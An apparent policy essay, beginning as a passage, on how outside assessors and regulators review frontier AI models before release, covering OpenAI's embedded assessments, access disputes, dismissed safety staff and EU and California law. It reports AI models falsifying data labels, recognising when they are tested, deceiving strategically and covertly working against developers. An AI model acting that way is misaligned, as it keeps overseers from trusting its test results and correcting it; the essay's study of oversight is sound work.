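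Because the chair of OpenAI's review group makes its decisions, adding members does not automatically catch more mistakes. A chair who ignored the other members would make as many mistakes as a lone reviewer. The group would do as well as one that votes if the chair asked each member for an honest opinion and followed the majority, but the chair can choose whether to do so. OpenAI could publish how many members agreed with each recommendation, even if the chair kept the final say.

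The framework doesn't specify who speaks first, so a chair or senior executive who opens by arguing for release could sway the rest. To guard against this, members could write down their views before the meeting, which would take almost no effort.

OpenAI's advisory group reports to the people responsible for the company's products and income, as NASA's safety staff once depended on the shuttle programme. Objections can also go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has a stronger power to halt a release than NASA's safety staff had in 1986 or 2003. But under OpenAI's framework, the committee gets its reports from leadership, so an objection could stop before reaching it, as happened before the Challenger launch. OpenAI could guard against this by letting any member of the advisory group take an objection directly to the committee.

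## Outside assessors and government reviewers of AI models

Every member of OpenAI's advisory group works for OpenAI, but developers can also bring in outside assessors, organisations that test a model or check a developer's safety claims and report what they find. Governments also run institutes that test models. These reviewers seldom have a vote on a release. Their influence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, what they are allowed to see, who can edit their reports and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

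On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings.

### Three days with Astra

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's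 alignment.

Suppose half of all models are safe, and 90% of the safe ones do well in safety tests. If only 20% of unsafe models do as well, a good result raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 82%. If unsafe models often recognise a test and 80% of them do well, the same result raises it only to 53%.

Giving outside assessors more time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only staff are using it. The danger depends partly on the company's controls, which outsiders can't examine if they see only the model.

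### The September pledge and the November agreements

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

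The four organisations that OpenAI chose have different jobs:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI lets it use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records |
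| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Goodfire's own platform, inside OpenAI |

OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausible, but noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took that as a sign of retreat. He still welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

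### Who chooses the assessors and who pays them

The FDA, not the drug company, chooses the experts who advise it on a drug, whereas OpenAI chooses the organisations that assess its own models. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening makes sense for people who will handle unreleased models, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

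Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but the hope of being asked back can still influence assessors, as it does ethics boards that applicants pay.

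An unpaid assessor can have that hope too, because access is valuable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce, though unpaid, therefore has some reason to keep OpenAI happy. This incentive is an inference from the terms, and there is no sign that it has affected Transluce's work.

Jobs and acquisitions can create stronger ties. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

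Assessors' staff also move to the companies they assess. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK government's AI institute before she returned to OpenAI. An assessor who hopes for such a job may hesitate to write a damaging report. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, or waiting times between roles. These periods make a quick job offer less tempting, but assessors can still plan for a later one.

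### What the assessors may see

Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning and study at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. They can also ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because a developer that refuses a reasonable request has to do so in public.

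In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that each assessor had a very narrow task, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

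OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who runs OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true. Access to training records and unreleased models is a real improvement on three days with a finished model. But Von Arx's point about employees is strong, because they can tell an assessor where to look. Some NASA engineers kept quiet about their doubts over Columbia because they feared ridicule. An OpenAI engineer with similar doubts may be unwilling to talk to an assessor if the company will hear about the conversation first.

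### Apollo's complaint

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months. They would examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

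The disagreement may be partly about timing. In November, OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and described the access only for the first. OpenAI may regard a narrow first stage as consistent with that plan, while Apollo expected more from the start. Timing would not explain the whole disagreement, since even the first stage was supposed to include several models.

How reassuring a favourable report should be depends heavily on its scope. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, that the problem is equally likely to be in any of Apollo's four areas, and that Apollo would find it 80% of the time if it looked in the right one. If Apollo examined all four areas and found nothing, the chance of a serious problem would fall to about 2%. If it examined only one and found nothing, the chance would still be about 8%. A reader who saw the headline but not the scope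 could easily mistake the one-area assessment for the full one.

### Who controls the report

OpenAI has loosened its control over what assessors publish. Contract extracts it released in November 2025 required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Results from unreleased models and the contract terms themselves were confidential, so an assessor bound by those terms could not tell readers how much freedom it had unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, among other works, for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

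Under the new agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, so the public may learn least about OpenAI's most capable models.

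Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the report but may also keep out a well-founded worry that nobody can yet prove, like Boisjoly's about the O-rings.

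*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, which give developers time to fix what an assessor finds before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but when the finding is that a company's safety claims are weak, it mostly benefits the company, especially if the company releases the model in the meantime.

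### Whether anyone has to act

Transluce's terms let it raise disputes but give it no vote on a release. It takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee also gets the full, unredacted report, so it has a source of evidence besides OpenAI's leadership. Outsiders will still be unable to tell whether the committee acted on a finding about an unreleased model.

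Apollo has assessed Anthropic's models but has no vote on their release. In May 2025, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised against releasing that version, according to Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic released a later one. The advice may have helped, but Anthropic decided how much improvement was enough. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. On a drug committee, an expert who can't reach a view at least leaves the company with one fewer yes vote.

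An outside report can also have an effect by influencing public opinion. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build stronger AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

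OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

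Korbak gives a different account, saying OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni, she says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT staff to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from what he shared with outsiders and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking to the press.

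OpenAI and its former employees agree that Korbak handled the contact with METR and that OpenAI then dismissed him over his handling of information, but they disagree about whether he broke a rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the evidence, which OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, so the rules may have been unclear.

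The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors less access. OpenAI has not ended that work, since METR is one of the four organisations it chose in November. OpenAI and Apollo dispute whether access has shrunk. Either way, the dismissals may affect assessments, because an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job may say as little as possible to the next assessor, even if OpenAI had a sound reason for the dismissal. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

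### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department. In August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Late that year, the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes checked whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development.

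Government officials choose and pay the staff of government institutes that review AI models, which makes the institutes more independent than assessors hired by developers. The institutes can also use classified information about weapons and hackers that a private organisation could not easily get.

But the agreements were voluntary, and they gave neither institute the power to block a release, whatever its tests found. A developer that disliked the testing could also withdraw from it. Like Transluce, government testers therefore need a company's goodwill to see its next model.

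### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer picks the evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But from August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

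California's law on frontier models, which the governor signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they use outside assessors and, for each new frontier model, how much those assessors were involved, but they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let an assessor's findings block a release.

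| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | A decision by OpenAI's leadership, its safety committee or its board |
| US and UK institutes, under the 2024 agreements | The governments | A decision by the developer |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | A decision by the developer, or an order from the Commission |
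| California's law | The developer, if it uses any | A decision by the developer |

No panel in these arrangements votes on whether the public should get the model. An AI developer can usually release its model unless somebody acts to prevent it. A drug company, by contrast, has to wait for the FDA's approval, so patients can't buy the drug if the FDA does nothing.

### Proposals for a power to block, and the fear of capture

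Several company leaders have asked for stricter rules. Constantin notes that in September 2026, Altman argued for a federal framework built on safety cases. Such a framework could put the burden of proof on the developer, depending on who judged the safety cases.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went into more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A finding of danger could then stop a model before it was built, and an official would decide instead of the company. Who appointed the evaluators would matter a great deal, because the official would rely on their evidence.

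In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The court requirement would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop a release, as happened before Challenger's launch. Because the risk would have to be imminent, the government might lose even over a very dangerous model if it couldn't say when the harm would come. The lack of licensing could make it easier for a developer to find a lenient evaluator, if developers chose their own evaluators. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

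David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Capture means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

This could happen with AI in two ways. Large developers can afford assessments and delays that would ruin a small competitor, so strict rules might protect the companies that asked for them. Reviewers might also become too close to the few companies that have frontier models to review, employ most of the experts and may later offer reviewers jobs. Exempting small developers, as California does from its heaviest duties, would reduce the first problem but not the second.

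The leaked bill gives the objection some support, because a company that expected to be regulated drafted rules that were easier on developers than the rival bill's. But the objection is a weak argument for leaving things as they are, because OpenAI already chooses its assessors, approves the staff Transluce sends, decides what Transluce may see and reads its report before the public does. A captured regulator might do no better, but a public body could at least have the power to choose the assessors and demand the records they need.
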